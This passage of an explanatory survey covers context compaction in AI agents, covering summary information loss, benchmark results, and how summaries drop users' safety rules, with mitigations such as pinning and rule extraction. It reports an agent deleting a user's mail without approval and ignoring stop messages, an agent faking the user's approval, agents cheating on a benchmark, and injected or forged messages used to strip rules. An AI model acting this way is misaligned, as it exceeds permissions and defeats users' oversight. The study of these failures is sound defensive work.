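A fixed trigger for compaction may also interrupt a task while the agent still needs the details. Busch and colleagues gave seven models a tool for compacting their own context whenever they chose. Claude Opus 5.5 used it between tasks, typically when its context had reached 50,000 to 80,000 tokens. It solved about as many tasks as it did in Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, at 34% lower cost. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote such long summaries that its longest session cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 in Codex. Haiku 5.5 never used the tool.

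### Why a summary has to lose something

Suppose an agent records 1,000 coin tosses and then has to compact the record to 500 bits, an example adapted from *You don't need long context* (2026). There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records but only 2⁵⁰⁰ possible summaries, so many different records must share a summary. *KVMem* (2026) explains that if two histories lead to the same summary but require different answers to a later question, an agent that has only the summary can't be right in both cases.

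Tirmazi and colleagues work out how much a summary of a given size can keep. They distinguish selection, in which the harness keeps some items unchanged and drops the rest, from generation, in which it may write any new text that fits. Generation can save space. Suppose the agent has to remember exactly which of 1,024 customers have written to the user. Selection keeps their customer numbers, which take 10 bits each and so up to 10,240 bits in total. Generation can instead write a list with one bit per customer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, which always takes 1,024 bits.

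The paper's main result is that generating a summary is equivalent to a well-studied problem called one-way communication. Alice has the full history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The model call that writes the summary corresponds to Alice, and the later call that uses it corresponds to Bob. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same. Mathematicians have worked out this length for many kinds of question.

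No model can get below this minimum, but the minimum depends on what questions might come later. If the user will only ask how many newsletters the agent has moved, a single number is enough. If the user might ask about any detail of any email, the summary can't be much shorter than the emails, even after the best possible compression.

An agent could avoid the problem by waiting for the question and then writing a new summary from the full log. In the earlier example, that costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes per question.

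### A test with 15,000 web addresses

The Bloom filter, which dates from 1970, is a nearly optimal way to summarize a list so that a program can check whether an item is on it. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item on the list, a formula picks several positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check an item later, the program looks at the bits in that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never on the list. If all are 1, it probably was, although other items may have set the same bits by chance.

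The size of the filter depends on the number of items, N, and on ε, the share of absent items that it wrongly reports as present:

bits = 1.44 × N × log₂(1/ε)

For 15,000 items and an error rate of 1%, this gives

1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64 ≈ 143,500 bits, or about 18 KB

No method that recognises every item on the list can guarantee this error rate with less than about 12.5 KB.

Tirmazi and colleagues used the Bloom filter to judge Anthropic's compaction service. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, which came to about 500,000 tokens or 910 KB of text. In the instructions for the summary, they explained that the model would later have to say whether particular addresses were on the list. In each of three runs, they then asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the list. Opus got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list still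 in the context, its error rate was 2%.

The summaries were about 1.8 KB long. A Bloom filter of that size would have been wrong about a third of the time, so their length explains only part of the failure. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal, but contained almost no information about which specific addresses were on it.

Tirmazi and colleagues point out that this result comes from one service, one model and an unusual kind of question. They suggest that a tool outside the context could maintain the filter, so the agent would get a reliable answer without keeping the list in its window.

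### How many facts survive

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how many facts the model could still recall after compaction. They invented 2,000 statements about how strongly certain drugs bind to their targets, and Claude summarised them, reducing 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When the researchers asked for 20 of the values, the model gave 8 correctly (40%). It said it didn't have the other 12, and made none up.

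The 40% is probably too high for the whole set, because the summary had only about 1.5 characters per fact, too few to write out 800 values with the names of the drugs. Zahn and Chana also repeated the test with four models, and none recovered more than 5% of the facts at 20-fold compression. Claude Opus did best at lower compression, recovering 80% at two-fold, 45% at five-fold and 15% at ten-fold. Some of the other models' results vary erratically, which is unsurprising with so few questions, but all four lost most of the facts by five-fold compression.

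These facts were also unusually hard to summarise, because the values followed no pattern and any of them might be tested. Zahn and Chana propose storing facts in a database instead, and a test like this suits that approach especially well.

Busch and colleagues found much less loss when there were only a few facts to keep. They planted up to 23 in each of their long coding sessions. Some were random ID numbers in a file that the researchers deleted after the agent read it, so the numbers remained only in the conversation. Across all the harnesses they compared, the agents lost just one planted fact. Not every fact had to survive a compaction, but the result suggests that a summary can hold a handful of distinctive details from hundreds of thousands of tokens, although it can't hold 2,000 details of equal importance.

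### Does compaction lower task scores?

If compaction removes so much, agents that compact more often should do worse at their tasks. Salle and colleagues tested this in OpenCode on three demanding benchmarks: reproducing a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), rebuilding a program without access to its source code (ProgramBench), and improving a small language model through further training (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times. At the highest, both averaged two or fewer.

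Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model in the study, was an exception on PaperBench, where it scored 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

Salle and colleagues also compared five methods at the lowest threshold:

- an ordinary summary by the model doing the task
- a summary combined with clearing old tool results
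- a summary with a copy of the full history saved to a file
- a summary written after removing old reasoning
- a summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5

None of the alternatives clearly beat the ordinary summary. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the researchers removed its old reasoning, and by the same amount when Haiku wrote the summaries. Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss in either case. A developer who wants to save money with a cheaper summariser would therefore have to test it with each model.

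The study based its main scores on only three papers and two programs, with two runs per task and setting, so it could easily have missed a small loss. Its PostTrainBench results varied too much to show whether the threshold mattered.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University, reports a much larger effect. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run partway through and had one of 12 models reduce the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish within the number of steps left in the original run. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. The step limit makes this a harsh test, because an agent that repeats any work may run out of steps, and even one with its full history might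 sometimes need more steps than the original run did.

### Why files on disk make the difference

CompAct-Bench results differ sharply between web search and coding, which the average doesn't show. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, grouped by how far the original run had progressed when the researchers interrupted it.

| Task and starting point | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
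| Web search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, with a summary and the changed files | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Coding, with the changed files only | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, with neither | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

An agent searching the web has almost all its findings in the conversation, so a later compaction puts more at risk. But in coding, much of the agent's progress is in the files it has changed. An agent given those files at the 75% point, without any history or summary, still finished 71.9% of the tasks.

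This helps explain why agents can lose most of the facts in Zahn and Chana's test and still do well in Salle and colleagues' benchmarks. Zahn and Chana gave the model only the summary, while the agents in the benchmarks could read their files again. The mailbox agent can likewise find a forgotten invoice in the mailbox and see from the folders how it sorted earlier mail. But an instruction the user typed halfway through may exist only in the conversation, and Salle and colleagues found that summaries often dropped rules even when task scores held up.

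When an agent loses information from its context, it takes extra steps to look it up again. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CliffCompaction*, on coding tasks with a small limit of 16,000 tokens. Without compaction, the agent took about 37 steps per task. Three methods that deleted old tool results each added more than four steps, almost all to reopen files, while ordinary summaries added only 1.3.

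Fewer extra steps aren't always a good sign. When a tool result is missing, the gap is obvious and the agent can fetch the file again, but a summary may look complete when it isn't, or present a guess as fact. Chen and colleagues found guesses presented as fact in 56.7% of the failed runs that ended too early, compared with 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. When a summary left out something essential, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work already done. *Prune the Summary* proposes checking each entry against the tool results and removing entries that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations.

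A harness can also create files to preserve information through compaction. Inspect can warn the model when compaction is close so that the model can save important details in a notes file. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's own software, describes a system that stores any message of more than 10,000 tokens as a file and puts only the first 1,000 tokens in the context. After a compaction, the system also saves the old context as a file that the agent can search. The engineer reports that this works well but gives no measurements.

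Salle and colleagues saw no such benefit from saving the old context. GPT-5.3-Codex even scored lower on PaperBench with the saved copy (0.24) than without it (0.38). A copy on disk helps only if the agent opens it at the right moment, and the agent may have no reason to look for a fact that the summary omits.

### Clearing old tool results

Clearing tool results is cheaper than summarising because it needs no extra model call. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on software-engineering tasks. In its version of clearing, called observation masking, the harness replaces tool results older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. Qwen3-Coder solved 54.8% of the tasks with masking and 53.8% with summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35.6% with masking and 36.0% with summaries. Masking was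 consistently the cheapest option.

These sessions were much shorter than those in Salle and colleagues' study, and the original request stayed in the context throughout. Reasoning and tool calls also accumulate under masking, so a very long job would still need a summary. The engineer in *Building an internal agent* first tried discarding old tool results and found that it worked poorly, so the success on coding tasks may not carry over to every kind of work.

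The saving also depends on when the harness clears the results, because under prompt caching a small deletion can cost more than it saves. Salle and colleagues tested a version that waits until it can free at least 20,000 tokens.

### Recursive language models

A harness can also keep a long text out of the window from the start. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text as a variable in a programming environment and tell the model that it is there. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by searching for a word or splitting it into parts. It can also send one part to a separate model call with a question and get back only the answer. The harness cuts off long printed output so that the text can't fill the window by accident. The version in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) sets this limit at 20,000 characters.

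To find the invoices in the mailbox, the model could write a program that splits the 20,000 emails into batches and uses a cheaper model to identify the invoices in each. At the prices given earlier, Haiku 5.5 could read all ten million tokens once for about $1 if each request stayed below 100,000 tokens.

This avoids the limit in Tirmazi and colleagues' theory because the model has the question before it reads the text, so each answer can leave out everything that doesn't matter to that question. But the model may have to read the whole text again for a new question.

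A recursive model is most useful when an answer depends on the whole text. Salle and colleagues cite results from Zhang, Kraska and Khattab for a GPT-5 agent that compacted its input. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a research test, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line. The recursive model outperformed this agent.

In those tests, the model had the whole text from the start, whereas an agent's history grows as it works. *You don't need long context* argues that an agent can search its history in a similar way, without keeping all of it in the window. Searching works well for facts, because a question about an invoice prompts the agent to look for the invoice. But a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" has to be in the window before the agent acts, because a request to tidy the mailbox gives the agent no reason to search for the rule.

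## Why do safety instructions disappear in compaction?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected the popular open-source AI agent OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had used the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting mail without asking.

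A screenshot in Yue's post shows her trying to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one meant to trash all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The posts that Willison quotes don't give a number of deleted emails.

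Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, but she didn't publish the summary that would confirm it. By her account, compaction happened before the deletions, so it can't have removed the stop messages she sent during them. The agent may have kept deleting mail because the harness held those messages back until a series of tool calls finished, or because one command was running in a loop without calling the model again. The model may also have received the messages and carried on anyway.

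### Repeating the accident

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a test mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from the archive of the energy company Enron. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers asked it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with the same summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion. The delete tool required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard.

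The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. The agent then deleted ten emails.

The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 runs. The researchers continued each run in five ways from the same summary, so the 25 sessions that kept the instruction came from just 5 of the 20 summaries.

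When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction was a large part of the problem but not all of it. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Only the user's message had changed, so a summary that described the task as deletion was still in the context and may have outweighed the rule.

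### How often a summary keeps a rule

In a much wider test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as drafting emails without sending them, using metric units, or searching the web before every answer. They inserted each one into 150 long histories, 50 each of chats, work with tools, and web research. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each history's summary still contained the instruction. A human checker examined 50 of the same summaries and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

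On average, across 24 combinations of summariser and history, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the eight summarisers didn't use a language model to write a summary. One kept only the last five turns and the other deleted individual words, and both kept almost no instructions. The table shows the other six summarisers.

| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
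|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The three downloadable models kept an average of 9% of the safety instructions and GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini was tested on longer histories (220,000 tokens) and in fewer trials. The compaction prompt also affected how many instructions survived. In its prompt, Anthropic asks for the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned. The coding agent Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences. This heading helped a great deal in the tool and research sessions, but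 not in the chats.

The chats may have been unrealistically hard. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations and put the instruction in the first one. A model could reasonably have treated the instruction as part of a conversation that had ended, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

Several other conditions changed the result:

- **Length.** In tool sessions of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. As the histories grew tenfold, the summaries stayed about the same length. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, they grew only from 533 to 631 tokens.
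- **Place.** With the same model and prompt, tool-session summaries kept 36% of instructions from the user's first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction.
- **Wording.** With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded instructions in tool sessions. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 19%, calling the instruction an important constraint raised it to 22%, and doing both raised it to 24%.
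- **Repetition.** Retention rose quickly as the user repeated the instruction up to ten times, and levelled off at around thirty.

In a further 126 cases, the rule was already part of a software problem that an agent had worked on, so the researchers didn't need to insert one. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

They also tested whether the model still followed six of the instructions. After compaction, gpt-oss-120b complied in 32% of the responses that the judge could score, compared with 28% when it had never received the instruction, so the compacted history barely helped. When the researchers placed the instruction directly after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%.

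### From a lost rule to a broken one

Chen's *Governance Decay* mainly measures what agents do once a policy is no longer in their context. The seven models it tested never broke a policy that was still there. Each model attempted nine tasks, such as a purchase above a company's $100 limit, three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. A program checked each tool call for the prohibited action.

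After one compaction, the models broke the policy in 30% of episodes. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the policy out from the start, the overall rate was 47%, so compaction undid almost two thirds of the policy's effect.

Whether the models violated the policy depended on whether it was still in the summary. The five models that Chen analysed this way never violated it in the 90 episodes where it survived, but did so in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Chen had planted text in some of these episodes to interfere with the summary. But when three other models checked 81 compaction episodes, their majority verdict gave almost the same split, with no violations in 18 episodes and violations in 40% of the other 63.

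A smaller experiment shows more directly that the missing policy was the cause. Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the policy, and the model broke the policy 60% of the time. When Chen put the policy back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

The 38% is close to the 37% in Wang and colleagues' mailbox study. In both studies, an agent that had lost the rule still did nothing wrong more than 60% of the time, so a user who watched only a few sessions could easily conclude that the rule was still in force.

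Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the policy in 15 attempts for each pair.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The model that wrote the summary affected violations more than the model that acted on it. The average violation rate was 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent, but the acting model also had an effect. With the same kind of summary from DeepSeek, Claude broke the policy about a third as often as DeepSeek did. GLM's good record in the main test came from its summaries, and it didn't carry over to other software. With LangMem, a summarising component that developers can add to their own agents,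 GLM broke the policy in 70% of 20 attempts.

Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as writing only in English, by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. The summaries may have dropped the general rules just as often, but models learn in training to refuse such requests, so they need the written rule less. "Ask before deleting anything" is more like a company policy, because deleting mail is normal and only the user's instruction forbids doing it without asking.

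The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. Compaction had no effect on a policy in the system prompt, because the harness kept the system prompt unchanged. It raised violations by 50 points when the same policy came from the user, 45 points when it came from a memory entry and 33 points when it came from a tool result.

### Several compactions in a row

These experiments mostly involved one compaction, but the mailbox agent with a million-token window would go through at least eleven. In a separate test, Chen found that violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

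Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules survive repeated compaction. They took 20 sets of configuration files from public software projects. Developers use these files to give agents rules, commands and background information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compressed the text to half its length, using the prompt behind Claude Code's compaction command. The request included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. 53% of the safety rules were left after one round, and 10% after five.

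Much of this decline comes from the shrinking space, since five halvings leave about 3% of the original text. When Sonnet compressed the files to a tenth of their length in a single step, it kept only 24% of the rules. Rules that survived the first round were also more likely to survive later ones. If every rule had a 53% chance of surviving each round, only 4% would survive all five, and more than that did.

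The scoring may have introduced errors in both directions. The researchers cut off any output that was too long before they scored it, so a rule near the end could count as lost even though Sonnet had kept it. A program counted a rule as preserved if it found the rule's key words, but human annotators judged that 28% of these rules in a sample from the experiment had become weaker, usually because a qualification was missing. Configuration files are also easier to protect than a conversation, since a harness can reload them from disk.

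Salle and colleagues tracked whether rules survived compaction over complete working sessions. In ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a program without access to its source code, the opening message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness replaced this message with the model's summary, so a rule survived only if the model included it in the summary. Across all compactions, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

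On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Nothing in the session restores a missing rule, but these averages probably exaggerate the decline for any one model. Opus compacted only about five times per run even at the lowest threshold, so the later summaries must have come mostly from the GPT models, which kept fewer rules from the start.

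Salle and colleagues don't attribute the cheating they observed to compaction, because the agents that broke the rules had started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. Cheating may even contribute to the loss of the rules, since an agent that is already copying the original program may be less likely to repeat a ban on copying in its summary.

The same researchers also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that were still in force when a compaction happened, then used another model call to check whether the next summary included each one. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions, or 75.5% according to a second judge. They lost 6% of the instructions about what the software should do, but 36% of those about how the agent should work and 37% of those about what it should leave alone.

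### Why the figures differ so much

The results for rules surviving in a summary range from 9% to 83%, even without the extreme cases.

| Study and material | Summarising model | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Various, in Claude Code | 81% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, files cut by half | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% |
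| Wang and colleagues, three kinds of history | GPT-5.4-mini | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, mailbox | gpt-oss-120b | 25% |
| Chen, short sessions with a tight word limit | Several | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, three kinds of history | Three downloadable models | 9% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |

Much of the range is due to the choice of summarising model. The highest and lowest figures in the table come from tests with the same harness, prompt and rules but different models. Newer or larger models aren't always better, though. When Zerhoudi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to halve the files, it kept 45% of the safety rules, slightly fewer than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. None of the four studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026 as summarisers.

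Much of the remaining loss occurs because the summaries are so short. Wang and colleagues report that their summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories, which left a few hundred tokens for everything. When Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the rate at which agents violated them rose from 7% to 28%. A deployed agent that gives its summary several thousand tokens should therefore lose fewer rules than the agents in these tests did.

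But Sonnet lost almost half the safety rules even when it only had to halve the text, so space isn't the only constraint. Those files were unusually dense. In the larger set they came from, each project had an average of 12 safety rules and 45 commands, all of which had to fit in the same space. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model had to pick out a single instruction from 100,000 tokens of unrelated work.

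The studies also counted different things as rules. The 81% from real sessions includes many descriptions of the software the user wanted, which summaries rarely lose. For instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, the figure is about 64%, which is the better comparison for an instruction like "ask before deleting anything". Salle and colleagues also counted an instruction as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it in some form.

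The 64% can't simply be compounded over the mailbox agent's eleven compactions, because the losses aren't independent and the coding sessions may not resemble work with email. But even if the chance of loss at each compaction were only 5%, instead of the 2% in the earlier example, the rule would survive all eleven only 57% of the time, unless the harness keeps the user's opening request unchanged.

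### Continuing and continuing correctly

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs rules only to continue correctly. For example, an agent can keep working after it forgets an instruction to leave a certain file alone, but not after it forgets which feature to build. This hypothesis fits most of the evidence.

A useful summary of the mailbox work would list the folders, the last batch of emails and the messages that look ready for deletion, because these all affect the agent's next step. The rule about asking may not have come up for hundreds of emails, and the summary seems complete without it. Summarizing can also turn a list of suggested deletions into a to-do list, as in the test session where the summary described the task as deleting spam.

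Asking for the rules in the summary prompt helps, but summaries still often omit them. The prompt in Salle and colleagues' experiments explicitly requested constraints that should persist, yet GPT-5.3-Codex left out all three rules in 80% of its summaries. When Wang and colleagues added a stronger request to Anthropic's prompt, retention in the chats rose but stayed below 40%.

An instruction's distance from the summary request seems to be a separate cause. The request comes at the end of the history, far from any instruction in the first message. When Wang and colleagues halved the tool sessions to 50,000 tokens, retention rose from 36% to 59% for instructions in the first message but only from 80% to 81% for those in the last. If the model selected instructions only by their usefulness for the task, their position should have made little difference. Similarly, models follow old rules less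 reliably in long contexts even without compaction.

A model can also fail to treat a sentence as a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a patient is allergic to penicillin. It states a fact, but an agent that prescribes medicine has to treat it as a prohibition. About half of the 564 safety sentences they collected from US drug labels were statements of fact like this. In their medical test, most of the rules Sonnet lost were worded this way.

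All of this happens without anyone intending it, but hostile text in the material an agent reads can make the loss more likely.

The loss is also easy to miss in testing because a short trial may never trigger compaction. Yue's test inbox was apparently too small to trigger it, so the agent's weeks of good behaviour there couldn't have revealed the problem she later had with her real inbox.

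## What does it cost to keep the instructions?

A rule such as "ask before deleting anything" is so short that a harness can easily keep it through every compaction. It is harder to recognise which sentences are rules, to notice when the user changes one, and to get the agent to obey. Remedies range from writing the rule in a protected place to having software block the action.

### Rules in the system prompt

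Compaction normally leaves the system prompt unchanged, so a rule there survives without any extra model calls. In Chen's tests, compaction didn't increase violations of policies in the system prompt.

Keeping the start of the conversation has the same effect if the rule is there. Chen also compared four ways of shortening the history. Agents broke the policy 38% of the time when the harness kept only the latest turns and 26% when a model wrote a summary. They never broke it when the harness kept the oldest turn as well, because that turn contained the policy.

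But most users of a finished product can't edit its system prompt, and its developer can't know every user's rules in advance. Adding a rule to the system prompt mid-session is also expensive, because the provider can no longer reuse its cache for the history that follows. With 800,000 tokens of history, the change would cost about $8 on Claude Fable 5.2. Leaving the new rule in the conversation and moving it to the system prompt at the next compaction is cheaper, because the provider has to process a new context then anyway.

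### Pinning

Pinning protects rules that arrive during the session. In Chen's version, the harness does the following:

1. It copies each rule, word for word, into a separate list that compaction can't change.
2. When the history gets too long, it has a model summarise it as usual.
3. It adds the list to the new context unchanged.
4. It checks that the new context still contains every rule.

The pinned policy took up about 47 tokens. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a policy in 27 attempts each. They also broke none when Chen planted text telling the summariser to leave the policy out, because the pinned copy is never summarised.

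A pinned rule might make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested whether agents would still take seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of 84 attempts, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted history. Pinning 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one caused no violations.

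A forged update can make an agent violate its pinned policies. Chen added a recent message, falsely attributed to the operator (the organisation running the agent), that cancelled the pinned policies. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced them only to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a forged one when both are just text in its context, so real updates need a separate channel. For the mailbox agent, this could be a settings page that only the user can edit.

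Pinning a rule also causes trouble when the user really does change it. If the user later writes "you can delete newsletters without asking", a harness that keeps adding the old rule gives the model two conflicting instructions. Pinning also works only for rules that the harness can quote. A user who has rejected every suggestion to delete tax receipts clearly wants to keep them, but the harness can't pin that preference if the user never wrote it down.

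### Extracting rules from the conversation

The harness has to find a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues run a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, after every user message to do this. The model receives the message, the agent's previous reply (to make sense of phrases like "do that from now on") and the rules found so far. They prompt it to check whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it clearly would, the model writes the rule as one sentence and the harness adds it to the list. At compaction, the harness puts the list after the summary.

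The table shows averages over six ways of compacting the history. Wang and colleagues used questions with two possible answers to measure compliance, so a model that guessed would score about 50%.

| History | Rules kept, summary only | Rules kept, with extractor | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
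| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extra calls are short. In 100,000-token chats, which averaged 257 user messages, they took at most 13 seconds per chat, or about 0.05 seconds per message. The mailbox agent's user might write only a few messages, so the calls would add almost no time. The extractor looks for rules only in the user's messages, so a sentence in an email can't become a rule, but the extractor also misses a company policy in a document that the agent opens.

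It was least reliable for rules about actions, such as "ask before deleting anything", keeping 88% of them on average and 83% in the chats. Expired rules are another weakness. Wang and colleagues define a rule as lasting until the user revises or revokes it, but they describe only how to add rules to the list.

### Sorting everything by type

Knowledge Triage, the method that Zerhoudi and colleagues propose, sorts everything in the agent's knowledge base, including facts that work as rules. It has five types: constraints, procedures, beliefs, preferences and records of past events. It then works as follows:

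1. GPT-5.4-mini gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for how much its removal could make some action unsafe. An item that scores above 0.5 counts as a constraint.
2. The harness keeps constraints and procedures unchanged, compresses beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders.
3. A program checks that the key words of every constraint are still there, and restores any missing constraint if there is room.
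4. If the constraints and procedures don't fit, the program marks the result as unsafe.

Through five rounds of halving, this kept about 96% of the safety rules, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with 10%. The 96% covers only rules the classifier had recognised, and in a separate test the classifier recognised 93% of rules on average. If both figures applied to the same files, about 89% of all the rules would survive.

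Scoring items by the effect of removing them helps identify rules worded as statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of these rules when the researchers asked it directly for an item's type, and 90% when they asked about the effect of removing the item. A simple search for words such as "never" and "must not" found none of them.

The method needs one model call per item, and each call takes about 0.9 seconds. Classifying a rule file with 100 items would take a minute and a half, and the harness would have to do this only once. But classifying the 1,800 emails the mailbox agent reads before its first compaction would take about 26 minutes if the calls ran one after another. For that job, it makes more sense to classify only the user's messages and any policy documents.

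### The minimum safe budget

Zerhoudi and colleagues define the minimum safe budget as the space needed to keep all constraints and procedures unchanged:

minimum safe budget = tokens in constraints + tokens in procedures

Suppose the user's rules take 300 tokens and the procedures for sorting mail take 2,000. The compacted context then needs at least 2,300 tokens to keep both. A 20,000-token summary has plenty of room for them, but the summaries of a few hundred tokens in Wang and colleagues' tests would be too small.

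If the space for instructions is below the minimum, the harness has to allow more space, lose some of the material, or split it into parts that the agent loads separately. When Zerhoudi and colleagues split configuration files, they copied each rule into every part it applied to. This added 14.5% to the total length on average. Most files needed no extra space, but in the worst case the length more than tripled.

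The unsafe warning matters because a compacted file can look complete when rules are missing. In a small group of files unusually dense with rules and procedures, the program marked 28% as unsafe. Without the check, these files appeared to have kept every rule but had lost more than half on average.

Keeping rules intact also leaves less room for everything else. When the researchers halved the files, Knowledge Triage preserved about half of the beliefs and preferences, while three crude text-cutting methods preserved 63% to 78%.

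The effect on agents' behaviour was mixed. In 200 medical scenarios, agents chose correctly 97% of the time with Knowledge Triage, 92.5% with summaries by Sonnet and 98% with the end of the text cut off, so the extra work had no clear benefit over cutting the text. On airline customer-service tasks, agents completed 26.5% with Knowledge Triage and 15.4% with the cut-off text, although the two contexts were of similar length.

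### Requiring approval

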